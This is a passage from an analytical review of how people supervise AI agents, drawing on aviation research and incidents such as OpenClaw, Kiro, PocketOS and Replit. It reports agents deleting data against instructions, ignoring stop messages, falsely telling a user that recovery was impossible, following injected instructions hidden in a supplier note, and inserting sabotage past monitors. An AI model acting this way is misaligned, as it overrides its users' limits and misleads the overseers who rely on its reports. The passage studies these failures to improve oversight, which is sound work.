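A delegation failure also may not surprise the user. "Expectations" here means how the user thinks the agent should behave, which can differ from how the user predicts it will behave. One user in the data watched most of an agent's actions because the agent so often departed from the request. That user had many failures to report but had come to anticipate them.

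Mittal and colleagues then showed descriptions of failures to 73 experienced users. The users thought the failures they rated as more severe were also harder to notice. If they are right, supervisors are least likely to catch the most serious problems. But these are only opinions about how noticeable the failures are, and users may have rated a failure as severe partly because it could go unnoticed.

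People who had experienced a failure considered it easier to notice than did people who only found it plausible. Experience may teach supervisors what to look for. Some people may also have experienced a failure without noticing it, and so reported that they had not. The same problem affects the finding that exposure of sensitive information was the failure fewest users had encountered, since users could report only the exposures they knew about.

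The categories are of limited use for counting the forces that people leave out. Mittal and colleagues excluded faults in the platform's infrastructure, such as outages and delays, and tasks beyond the agent's ability. This makes sense in a study of agents' conduct, but it removes some forces that users can't see. For instance, they would probably have excluded a complaint about worse answers during Anthropic's server faults in 2025.

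The 23 categories also describe what the agent did, not why. An agent might delete files against its user's instructions because compaction dropped the instructions, which would be an omitted force, or because the model received them and acted against them. Both cases could go into the same category.

### Does a better mental model improve oversight?

If omissions cause surprises, teaching people more about a system should help them supervise it. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, tested a version of this idea with an AI writing assistant. They asked 48 people who knew little about such tools to write a cover letter under time pressure. Everyone watched a video on how to use the assistant, and one group's video also explained how it worked. The researchers made the assistant include spelling or grammatical mistakes in some of its suggestions.

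Rismani and colleagues expected the group with the fuller explanation to catch more mistakes. That group understood the system better and found it easier to use, but their letters contained more grammatical errors, and they tended to accept a higher proportion of the flawed suggestions. The researchers think understanding the assistant may have made people trust it too much.

The evidence for this is mixed. A pilot with eight people found the opposite result. Mistakes appeared in 11% of the suggestions accepted by people with the fuller explanation and 22% of those accepted by the others. Rismani and colleagues also cite research in which drivers who understood the logic of adaptive cruise control were better at overriding it than drivers who knew only how to operate it.

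One difference is that understanding cruise control helps a driver know when it might fail, whereas the researchers inserted the writing assistant's mistakes at a fixed rate. Both groups left this source of mistakes out of their mental models. Someone who understands how a language model normally produces text has, if anything, more reason to expect good grammar, so that knowledge may have made the inserted mistakes harder to suspect.

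Catching a spelling mistake also depends more on proofreading than on prediction. So the experiment suggests that general knowledge of a system can increase trust without improving supervision, but it doesn't show whether people supervise better when they know about the particular component causing trouble.

### An experiment to test the explanation

In *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a research workshop proposal, Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027) list many ways to find out what people think is inside a system, including interviews, drawings and prediction tests. They point out that each method makes different assumptions about what a mental model is, so the results are hard to compare.

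One of their examples suits a prediction test. A user may believe that a coding agent can't read the files listed in ".gitignore", a file that tells the program Git which files not to track. If the agent can read them, the user may unknowingly send sensitive data to another company. Asking the user "Will the agent open this file?" would reveal the mistake before it did any harm.

None of the user studies above changed a hidden component, recorded people's predictions and then measured who was surprised. An experiment that did so could use the bakery's website again, with a task such as correcting collection dates without changing the database:

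1. Some days beforehand, experienced users of coding agents list everything they think could change what an agent does.
2. Each user supervises an agent on several similar tasks. On some of them, chosen at random, the researchers change one hidden component. They might make context compaction drop the ban on changing the database, or add a misleading note to the agent's memory. The screen looks the same either way.
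3. At a set point, the agent pauses and the user estimates the probability of each possible next action.
4. The agent continues. The user rates how surprising its action was, and can intervene.
5. The user explains what happened and chooses one check to confirm the explanation. Only then do the researchers show a list of possible causes and ask again.

The repeated question in the last step, like Sarter and Woods's follow-up question about the autothrottle, helps separate users who didn't know about a component from those who knew about it but didn't think of it. However, the list also gives users a hint.

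Researchers could measure surprise without relying on the user's rating. If a user gave probability p to the action that occurred, a standard score is:

surprise = −log₂ p

Suppose the agent changes the database in 80% of runs once compaction has dropped the ban. A user who thinks the ban is still there gives this a probability of 10% and scores 3.3 when it happens, while a user who knows the ban is gone gives it 80% and scores 0.3. In the other 20% of runs, the agent leaves the database alone and the less informed user does better, scoring 0.2 against 2.3. Leaving out the compaction worsens the user's average score by about 2 points.

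To calculate this, the researchers would need to run the agent many times with and without each change. An agent can respond differently to the same input, so one odd action would not show that the hidden change caused it.

If omissions explain the surprises, users should be most surprised when the component that changed was missing from their own list. If over-trust explains them, users who trust the system should be surprised whichever component changed. Recordings of what users looked at would help identify those who weren't paying attention.

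Some tasks should serve as controls, with nothing hidden changed. In these, the ban would stay in the agent's input, and the researchers would use runs in which the agent broke it anyway. If these runs surprised users as much as the others did, the forces users leave out would explain less of their surprise than they seem to.

Users who leave a component off their list may also have less experience overall. The researchers could control for this by explaining one component to a randomly chosen half of the users. If the explanation reduced surprise only when that component changed, that would be strong evidence that not knowing about the component had caused the surprise.

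The measurements could change the result, because a user who has to estimate probabilities will probably think harder about the agent than someone at work would. A comparison group could therefore supervise the same tasks without making predictions, and afterwards report only their surprise and explanation.

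## Do incidents with AI agents follow the same pattern?

Until someone runs an experiment like that, the best evidence about agents at work comes from incidents. Five questions help to decide whether an omitted force explains one:

1. Which force did the supervisor leave out?
2. Who controlled it?
3. What did the supervisor believe beforehand?
4. How did the mismatch come to light?
5. Does another explanation fit better?

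The supervisor's earlier belief is usually the hardest of these to establish. Without evidence of that belief, an explanation based on an omitted force is open to the hindsight objection.

### OpenClaw and the deleted emails

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to go through her email. Her instruction, reproduced in Willison (2026), was to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to." The agent started deleting messages anyway. A screenshot shows Yue asking at 6:00 pm what it was doing and telling it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03, while it went on issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was running on. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails by the time she ended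 the process there.

Yue blamed context compaction. The same instruction had worked well on a "toy inbox", but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction.

If she is right, the omitted force was compaction. OpenClaw's developers controlled how it worked, but Yue had some control over what it could remove. Tom's Hardware notes that text in the agent's memory file survives compaction, so she could have put the instruction there. She expected the instruction to hold because it had held in her toy inbox, but if that inbox was too small to trigger compaction, this was no evidence that the instruction would hold in a large one. She discovered the problem from what the agent did, as pilots usually discover problems from what the aircraft does. She may have known about compaction and not thought of it, or learned about it while looking for the cause.

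Yue made the diagnosis herself. According to CoClaw, a website that reviewed the incident, the public record shows that the requirement for her approval was lost and includes her explanation that compaction played a role. Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails* reports that the agent later acknowledged violating its instructions and apologised. The apology doesn't show whether the instruction was still in the model's input when the deletions began. The model may have had it and acted against it, but a model can also generate such an apology after a user repeats a lost instruction. A copy of the input from just after the compaction would be much better evidence.

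Compaction also doesn't explain well why the agent kept going after Yue told it to stop, because those messages were new. The harness may have held them until the agent finished its current run of commands. In that case, Yue had also not accounted for the harness's rule for handling messages. Or the model may have received the messages and continued anyway, which would be a failure to follow instructions.

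### Kiro and the engineer's permissions

In December 2025, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, used its own coding agent, Kiro, to fix a bug. According to Wang, Zhu and colleagues, Kiro deleted and recreated the environment it was working on, which caused an outage of about 13 hours in mainland China for Cost Explorer, a service that helps customers track their AWS spending.

After the Financial Times reported this in February 2026, Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It called the event extremely limited and said no customers had enquired about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer was using a role (a set of permissions) broader than expected.

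According to the Financial Times, as summarised by The Decoder, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them that person's permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require. AWS has since made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use.

Amazon offers its explanation as an alternative to blaming AI, but it describes something very like an omitted force. The role allowed more than someone expected, though Amazon doesn't say who, and whoever set up the role controlled what it allowed. If the engineer didn't know how much the role allowed, this was an unknown force, but if the engineer knew and let Kiro work alone anyway, over-trust fits better. A senior Amazon employee gave some support for over-trust, telling the Financial Times that engineers had let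 the agent work "without intervention" and that the results were "entirely foreseeable". However, the employee was describing two outages, and Amazon says the report of a second is "entirely false".

Amazon also argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. A person with that role could have deleted the environment too, but might have chosen a smaller repair for the bug. The outage required both the permission to delete the environment and the agent's choice to do so, and Amazon explains only the permission. In its statement, Amazon also doesn't say how the engineer discovered what had happened.

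A 2026 incident at the company PocketOS is a clearer example of a hidden permission. During a routine task, a coding agent made by Cursor used an access token, a kind of digital key, that someone had issued for managing internet domains. According to Wang, Zhu and colleagues, the token also "silently" carried the authority to destroy production data. The agent deleted the company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds, too quickly for even a perfect display to have helped a supervisor much. The agent later generated a statement that it had violated every principle it was given, so it may also have acted against its instructions.

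A supervisor can also rely on a barrier that isn't there. In 2026, AI laboratories disclosed that models under evaluation had reached real organisations because of misconfigured test environments. Anadolu Agency reported one such disclosure, by Anthropic, in July. The people who configure and run a test are responsible for isolating it. If they believed the environment was sealed off, their prediction included a force that was absent, which is the reverse of leaving out one that is present.

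### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app by describing what he wanted to Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze, meaning the agent was not to change anything without permission. The agent then deleted a database with records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

Lemkin had imposed the freeze himself, so it was part of his mental model. If the AI model received the instruction and ran the commands anyway, he had overestimated how strongly the instruction would constrain the agent. The freeze existed only as text, and Lemkin complained in a post that there was no way to enforce one. The post is quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), which reproduces an article from The Register.

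But he also had reason to expect the agent to break the freeze. In another post, quoted by LatestLY, he described returning to work that day despite Replit "constantly ignoring code freezes". Another broken freeze would hardly have surprised him if it had damaged only a few pages.

He was surprised partly because he didn't know what data the agent could reach. SaaStr's own account describes the mixing of development and production data as the biggest issue, and adds, "We never thought preview and dev databases would be … the same single database." Replit had decided to use one database for both development and production, so when the agent disobeyed an instruction, live data was lost.

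The incident therefore contained at least three surprises, and Replit responded to each of them differently:

| What surprised Lemkin | Explanation that fits best | Replit's response |
|---|---|---|
| The agent made changes during a freeze | He knew about the instruction but overestimated its effect | A planned mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them |
| Work on the app destroyed live data | He didn't know that development and production shared a database | Separate databases |
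| He recovered data that the agent had reported as lost | He believed a false report | Better access to Replit's documentation for the agent |

Separating the databases would have protected the live data even if the agent had ignored the freeze. According to Replit's current documentation, agent sessions connect to the development database. The agent also now reads production data through a read-only copy, but neither change makes it more likely to follow an instruction.

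The evidence that the agent disobeyed Lemkin is weaker than his posts suggest. The Stack points out that he published neither his exact prompts nor the full sequence of events. SaaStr mentions more than 100 hours of work with the agent, so compaction or instruction fade-out could have weakened the effect of the freeze instruction. Lemkin did repeat his instructions, which makes it less likely that the agent lost them completely, but the accounts differ on what he repeated. SaaStr's account connects his eleven warnings in capital letters to the freeze, while The Register's article mentions them just after describing a database of fictional people that the agent had created.

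### A false report about recovery

After the deletion, the agent reported that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of a project, was impossible. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway, and it worked. The Stack reported that Replit's introductory documentation already stated that rollbacks covered database changes.

The rollback function was available, but the agent's report had led Lemkin to believe it wasn't. His mental model was therefore wrong about a part of the system he knew existed. Unlike Yue's, his mistake did not come from forgetting something or trusting an earlier success. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would have challenged the report if he had known better how often AI systems "lie".

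"Lie" implies that the agent had the right information and concealed it. A simpler possible explanation, from SaaStr's account, is that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollbacks. That would explain why it was wrong about the rollback function. It would not fully explain the claim that all versions were gone, because an agent without that information could have said it didn't know.

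The deletion removed the data, but the loss could have become permanent if Lemkin had believed the false report and not tried the one recovery method that worked.

### What 695 incidents show

A few well-known incidents may not be typical. Wang, Zhu and colleagues looked for patterns in a much larger collection from two public databases, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, which together contained 3,754 records in June 2026. They searched for the names of 98 agent products, for records tagged "agentic", and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They excluded 255 that didn't involve a real agent, caused no actual failure or harm, or didn't concern interaction between an agent and people.

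The researchers checked 280 of the records the search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study. If the rest were similar, the search missed about 230 incidents, but all 23 fit the existing categories.

Two researchers developed the categories from a random sample of 200 incidents, revising them more than sixteen times. They then coded 139 incidents separately to check their agreement, which ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 across the categories, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They also coded 453 incidents as low-autonomy, meaning a person was involved in each contribution the agent made, and the other 242 as high-autonomy, meaning the agent took the lead between points of human involvement. "Agent" is used broadly here, and many of the low-autonomy incidents involved chatbots and voice assistants.

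The result was 12 failure modes. One incident can belong to several, so the totals add up to more than 695.

| Failure mode | What went wrong | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | People didn't know they were dealing with an AI, or in what role | 63 | 25 | 88 |
| Unclear provenance | Users couldn't tell where information came from | 184 | 40 | 224 |
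| Limited visibility | Users couldn't tell what the agent was doing, had done or would do | 19 | 19 | 38 |
| Insufficient control | Users couldn't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 45 | 36 | 81 |
| Boundary violation | The agent went beyond what users understood they had delegated | 170 | 91 | 261 |
| Failure goes undetected | Nobody noticed an error before it had further effects | 114 | 38 | 152 |
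| No timely intervention | People saw the problem too late to stop it | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | Attempts to stop the agent or hand over to a person failed | 25 | 17 | 42 |
| No effective repair | People couldn't undo or correct the result | 22 | 20 | 42 |
| Accumulated behavioural drift | Behaviour moved away from its purpose over time | 43 | 13 | 56 |
| Overextension of delegated authority | Permission for one purpose spread to others | 16 | 28 | 44 |
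| Unhealthy dependency | People relied on the agent for support, judgement or supervision | 49 | 5 | 54 |

All 12 modes appeared at both levels of autonomy. Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that greater autonomy changes the form of a failure more often than its type. For example, limited visibility might mean that a user can't see one setting at low autonomy, or which files an agent is removing at high autonomy. But the researchers built the categories from both groups together, and most of the incidents were low-autonomy. They acknowledge that the result partly reflects this method, and that a collection with more autonomous agents might have led to different categories.

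Limited visibility seems to be the mode closest to an omitted force, and it appeared in only 38 incidents (5.5%). Boundary violation was the most common mode, at 37.6%. Neither figure is a count of omitted forces. Boundary violation includes cases in which users didn't know what an agent could reach, as when Snapchat's chatbot denied having access to a user's location and then named the nearest McDonald's. It also includes cases in which an agent did more than the user had asked, even if the user knew everything it could reach.

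These categories do not show whether an omission contributed to an incident. Wang, Zhu and colleagues use OpenClaw as an example of failed intervention, Kiro of overextended authority, PocketOS of no timely intervention and Replit of insufficient control. A hidden or forgotten force may have contributed to all four incidents.

### Why incident records rarely show beliefs

Wang, Zhu and colleagues deliberately based their categories on observable evidence, not on people's inferred mental states. They had little choice, because the databases summarise press reports, and reporters usually start investigating after the event. A reporter can often find out what an agent deleted and how long a service was down, but someone has to ask the supervisor what they expected, and by then the supervisor knows the outcome.

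The databases also lack fields for facts that could help readers infer what was expected. According to Wang, Zhu and colleagues, neither records how autonomous the agent was, how many actions it took after the last human input, or whether it had to stop for approval.

People who know more about an incident may have reasons to describe it in a particular way. Fortune (2026) reports that internal Amazon documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents. It adds that, according to CNBC, someone deleted the reference to AI before a meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it.

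Details can also change when one account summarises another. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, calls Kiro's changes "unauthorized" and the event a malfunction. But in both Amazon's and the Financial Times's accounts, the tool had permission to make the changes. Someone who read only the OECD entry might look for a fault in the agent and never ask what the engineer thought the role allowed.

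Aviation accident investigators often have better evidence. A cockpit recorder captures what pilots say before they know the outcome, and investigators can compare the recording with training records and manuals. An agent's conversation log could serve a similar purpose. Yue's case is easier to analyse than the others because she published her instruction and the messages she sent during the deletions.

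### Where the comparison with aviation breaks down

An autopilot has a limited number of modes and fixed rules for moving between them, which is why Rushby could search a model of one for surprises. A pilot who knew all the rules and the current state could predict what the autopilot would do next. An agent has no such set of modes and rules, and the same input can lead to different actions, so even a complete list of forces may show only what the agent could do. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Even if he had known about the model, the shopping website and his stored payment card, he might not have predicted the purchase.

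The supervisors also differ in training. Airline pilots train and take tests on a particular aircraft. Anyone can start using an agent, and Replit has promoted its product with the story of a manager who had "0 coding skills". But lack of training can't be the whole explanation. Yue works on AI safety and the Kiro case involved professional engineers, yet neither had anything like an aircraft manual that specified what a summary would leave out or what a role would allow. Pilots sometimes lack this kind of information too, as the crew of Scandinavian 751 did.

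Components of an agent can also change much faster than those of an aircraft. The aircraft at Nagoya had still not received a modification that Airbus had recommended ten months earlier. Replit announced its separate databases within days of the deletion and, according to SaaStr, said it would move existing apps to them automatically. This made the apps safer, but a user who had correctly learned that there was only one database would now be wrong. As with the changes to GPT-4o and Claude Code, experience with an earlier version can become misleading even though the product's name hasn't changed.

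Finally, agents describe their own actions. Norman wanted automation that could mention a problem as naturally as a good first officer would, and an agent can at least put a problem into words. But an agent's account of itself is more text generated by a model, whereas an autopilot's mode label comes directly from the autopilot's state. The account may be accurate, particularly if the model has access to a record of its commands. In Lemkin's case, the agent's account was wrong about the most important fact and misled him more than no account would have.

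These descriptions can also mislead people who investigate an incident later. The Replit agent attributed the deletion to panic in its messages, and SaaStr's account repeats that explanation. A pilot's report of having panicked gives investigators first-hand evidence of the pilot's state of mind, but a model can generate the same sentence, whatever led to the command, because people often explain mistakes that way.

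## What makes such surprises less likely?

The best remedy depends on why a force is missing from the supervisor's prediction. People who have never heard of the force need to learn about it, people who forget it need a reminder at the right moment, and people who wrongly think it is off need to see that it is on. Designers can also limit what the force can do, so that leaving it out of a prediction matters less.

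### Telling supervisors about a force, or limiting it

The 737 MAX is an example of both approaches. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA told pilots how to recognise and stop the stabilizer movements that MCAS caused, but the Ethiopian Airlines crew still lost control. Boeing also changed MCAS itself. The software the FAA approved in November 2020 compares the two angle-of-attack sensors and keeps MCAS off if they disagree too much. It normally lets MCAS act only once each time the angle gets too high, and never lets it move the stabilizer further than pilots can counter with the control column.

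With these limits, a false reading like those on the accident flights should no longer trigger MCAS, even if the pilots have never heard of it. But the aircraft loses MCAS when its sensors disagree. The FAA also required new pilot training, so the aircraft's later record can't show how much each change contributed.

Information is a weaker protection because people can forget it. Drivers in Beggiato and Krems's study tended to forget limitations they never encountered. Information can also make people trust a system too much, which may have happened in Rismani and colleagues' experiment with a writing assistant.

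Users of AI agents also need to hear about changes. A useful notice would make clear which prediction to revise, as in "The agent can now send email without asking" rather than "We've improved the agent." In a survey, Neumann and colleagues found demand for information after updates, but they didn't test whether it prevents surprises.

### Showing what the automation will do next

Pilots can know every mode and still not realize which one is active. In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, Johnson and Pritchett (1995) had 12 airline pilots fly simulated approaches in a mode that controls the angle of descent. During one approach, an experimenter triggered a different mode, which made the aircraft descend too fast. Ten of the 12 didn't detect this until the aircraft was well off its intended path.

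One remedy is a display that names the automation's current goal. Feary, McCrobie and colleagues (1998), in *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding*, tested one for the MD-11 airliner, whose guidance software used 289 rules to choose its targets and modes. The existing display, for example, showed "PITCH" and "IDLE" in two situations that pilots needed to tell apart, and only the target speed differed. In one, the aircraft had started down late and was speeding up to get back to its planned path. In the other, the path was too steep and the aircraft was holding its speed until the path became shallower. The new display showed "LATE DESCENT" in the first case and "DESCENT OVERSPEED" in the second.

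Twenty-seven MD-11 pilots flew a simulated trip from Portland to Seattle. One group used the existing display and had no extra training. Another used the same display but spent up to two hours the night before on a computer course about the guidance software. The third took the course and used a new display. The researchers stopped the simulator eight times to ask the pilots what the aircraft was doing and what would happen next.

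| Measure | No training, old display | Training, old display | Training, new display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the current behaviour correctly | 60% | 70% | 83% |
| Predicted what the display would show next | 79% | 86% | 91% |
| Answered a written quiz about the next situation | 79% | 77% | 83% |
| Average experience on the MD-11 | 1,672 hours | 1,022 hours | 604 hours |

Training alone made no significant difference, but the groups were so small that the study could have missed a modest benefit. The pilots who had both the training and the new display did best, despite having the least experience on the aircraft. Feary and colleagues acknowledge that these pilots also had an easier task. They had to predict one plain-language label instead of two technical ones, and the quiz used the same labels as the new display. No group had the display without the training, so the display's separate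 effect is unknown.

Stopping the simulator to ask pilots to predict the next mode also reminded them to think about it, and they wouldn't get that reminder in flight. A pilot who can predict the mode when asked may not think about it during a busy descent. The study is therefore better evidence that the display helped pilots understand the automation than that it would prevent surprises.

Extra information can also compete for a pilot's attention. After the 737 MAX accidents, the NTSB recommended that the FAA develop standards for systems that help pilots identify the most urgent problem when several warnings appear at once. It compared the accidents with the 2009 crash of Air France 447, when a series of failure messages didn't help the crew work out that their airspeed sensors were blocked.

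### Showing what an agent has done

An agent's log can contain every step and still make the important one easy to miss. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people check the work of an agent that uses a web browser. In their first study, 12 people asked the agent whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. It gave a wrong answer in ten of the 12 attempts. In six, it couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those six people noticed.

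A second study compared ways of summarising the log. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The study tested each format on different tasks, so the comparison is rough. People often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable, and a flowchart draws attention to the process.

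The researchers then built a display that linked the requirements and assumptions to the evidence in the log. Twelve new people each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the old display for four and the new one for four. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, but the paper's detailed results imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that accuracy rose only because they rejected two correct answers with the old display and none with the new one.

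People who caught an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old, but the difference could be due to chance in such a small study. People who missed an error were more confident with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 with the old. The display may have encouraged this because its green ticks relied on the agent's own account, so it ticked a requirement even when the log wrongly recorded that the agent had met it.

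In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested a display that doesn't rely on the agent's own description of what it did. In their example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent follows hidden instructions in a supplier's note and copies the full invoice data into "report.csv", then asks for approval to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are allowed, so the request looks harmless unless the user knows what the file contains.

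The system records what each tool does and tracks which files come from which data, so it can tell the user, for example, that an attachment contains raw invoice rows. In the experiment, 80 volunteers each used one of four displays (20 per display) and judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's rules.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
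|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original rules and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Unlike the browser study, this one found a large improvement in error detection. Most of the improvement came from disclosure at the moment of decision, which gave reviewers facts they had lacked. Reviewers also became slightly more reluctant to approve harmless requests, but this change was far smaller than the improvement in error detection, so general caution doesn't explain the result.

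The last two displays contained the same facts. In Woods and Sarter's terms, the log made the data available and the consequence statement made it more observable. The consequence statement reduced harmful approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either display. The consequence statements were always correct, so the experiment can't show whether people would notice a wrong one.

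### Showing what is on and who is in charge

Supervisors need to see each force's current status so that they don't assume one is off when it is on, or count on one that has stopped. Such mistakes are a bigger problem when one person supervises several agents. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who ran several coding agents at once. The developers sometimes failed to notice that an agent had stalled or was waiting for an answer.

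The researchers built a tool with a planner, a log and a dashboard that shows which agents need attention. Sixteen developers did similar short coding tasks with and without it. With the tool, they completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and put less effort into keeping track of the agents. But they didn't report significantly more control or more success in redirecting agents, and a developer can know that an agent has finished without knowing whether its work is correct.

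Even an explicit warning may not be enough. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. When a monitor warned them, 56% still accepted the malicious code.

Status can also change just after someone checks it, as it may have done for the captain in the NASA simulator. A confirmed handover reduces this risk, as when one pilot gives control of an aircraft to another and both confirm it aloud. An agent's harness could answer a "stop" message by listing the commands it has cancelled and any that are still running, which might have helped Summer Yue when OpenClaw kept deleting her emails. The list should come from the harness's records, not from the model. Hossain and colleagues apply the same idea to approvals with a system that ties each approval to the exact action the user reviewed and checks again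 if the details change.

When controllers can give conflicting instructions, there also needs to be a rule about which instruction prevails. At Überlingen, the rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules now require crews to follow their collision-avoidance system even if an air traffic controller instructs them otherwise. A simple rule for AI agents would be that if the user, deployer or tool provider bans an irreversible action, the ban overrides permission from the others. This would block some legitimate work, and someone would still have to enforce it outside the model because an agent can violate a written ban, as Replit's agent did when it deleted a database despite being told in writing not to make changes.

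### Looking for mismatches before an incident

Leveson's account of accidents as failures of control is also the basis of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards in advance. The standard guide is the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). Analysts ask how each controller could take a harmful action, including when every part works as designed. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose legs vibrate as they unfold. The vibration produces a false touchdown signal, so the computer switches off the thrusters while the spacecraft is still in the air.

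The method has four steps, which Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, also outlines:

1. Define the purpose of the analysis, including the losses to prevent and the boundary of the system.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who controls what and what feedback they get.
3. Identify unsafe control actions. An action can be unsafe because a controller doesn't take it, takes it in the wrong situation, takes it at the wrong time, or stops too soon or continues too long.
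4. Work out scenarios that could lead to those actions or to a loss.

Suppose a bakery's owner asks an agent to draft an email saying that the shop will close on 1 May, and to save it for her to check. The agent uses another company's email service, which has recently begun to send any saved draft automatically on the date in its "date" field. The loss to prevent is customers receiving a wrong message. The second step gives this control structure:

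| Party | Control actions | Feedback | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner (user) | Gives the task and approves actions | "Draft saved" | No email goes out until she approves it |
| Deployer | Decides which tool calls need approval | Error reports and complaints | Saving a draft can't send an email |
| Email company (tool provider) | Decides what each tool call does | Numbers of drafts saved and sent | Anyone who enters a date wants the email sent then |

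In the third step, the deployer's rule that the agent can save drafts without approval is safe for an ordinary draft but unsafe for one with a date. In the scenario the analysts find in the fourth step, the agent enters 1 May because the owner mentioned it, the harness lets the call through, and the owner sees "Draft saved". If she hasn't checked the draft by 1 May, the service sends it anyway.

The deployer's mental model was correct until the email company changed its service. A change notice could correct it if someone at the deployer read the notice in time. It would be more reliable for the email company to require a separate permission for automatic sending, because that would protect the owner even if the deployer never learned about the feature.

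Analysts can overlook the new feature just as the deployer did. STPA prompts them to ask who can change what a tool call does, but they still need an answer from the email company. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid this difficulty by considering only systems where one organisation controls every agent's setup. They warn that even then, a group of individually safe agents may not be safe together.

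Researchers have begun to apply STPA to AI systems, mainly in worked demonstrations. These show that the method can produce plausible scenarios, but they don't show whether it finds the ones that later cause harm. Researchers could test this by giving the same agent to teams using different methods and comparing each team's predictions with later failures. Reid and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of evidence, such as simulations, records from real use and deliberate attempts to make the system fail.

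### Do agents weaken the people who supervise them?

Displays, notices and approvals all depend on a supervisor who is paying attention. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents undermine the oversight they rely on, or that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument has four main steps:

1. Good supervision requires expertise, sustained attention and an up-to-date understanding of what the agent is doing.
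2. Agents produce more text than people can review and ask for approval so often that people stop reading the requests.
3. People who hand over their work get less practice at it, so they become worse at judging it. Beginners may never learn to do it.
4. Developers may use approvals to train agents. This could reward confident, easily skimmed reports, which tired supervisors approve even more readily.

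Bainbridge made a similar point about lost practice in 1983, and research on people who monitor machines makes approval fatigue plausible. The training loop is more speculative, and Mitchell and colleagues call it a potential one. Their position paper has no new experiment. Its evidence includes developers' own reports and a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI, but neither shows how supervising agents for months affects someone's ability to catch errors.

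They agree that better tools will help, but a clearer explanation still needs an alert reader, and an interface can't make up for exhaustion or missing expertise. So they also recommend breaks, rotating staff between tasks, regular practice without AI, and planting known errors to check whether supervisors still catch them.

The interface studies can't settle this disagreement. Sessions lasted an hour in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies and about 20 minutes in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, too short for anyone to lose a skill. Half the requests in that experiment were harmful, whereas someone at work might approve hundreds of harmless ones before seeing a harmful one. Still, reviewers in the same experiment who received the relevant facts made much better decisions, which suggests that worn-out supervisors aren't the only cause of bad approvals. Planting errors over several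 months, with different displays for different groups, would test both explanations.

Another option is to rely less on the supervisor by reducing the number of components that can act independently. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of strategies for overseeing computer-use agents. The choice of strategy affected how many problematic actions users faced more than it affected their ability to correct them. If that finding holds, preventing such actions may achieve more than helping people respond to them.

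Hossain and colleagues also tested this approach by letting their monitor block actions without asking anyone. They ran two small AI models through simulated attacks, with 120 runs per model in each condition. Blocking reduced the number of runs in which the agent carried out a forbidden action from 52 to 6 with one model and from 58 to 7 with the other. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs.

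These results depended on good records and on the user's own rules. When some records were missing and the monitor blocked whatever it couldn't check, the share of harmless runs completed fell to 76.7%. In a separate test, removing the user's rules reduced the share of violations the monitor caught from 86.2% to 37.5%, for violations that built up over several steps, and tripled its false alarms.

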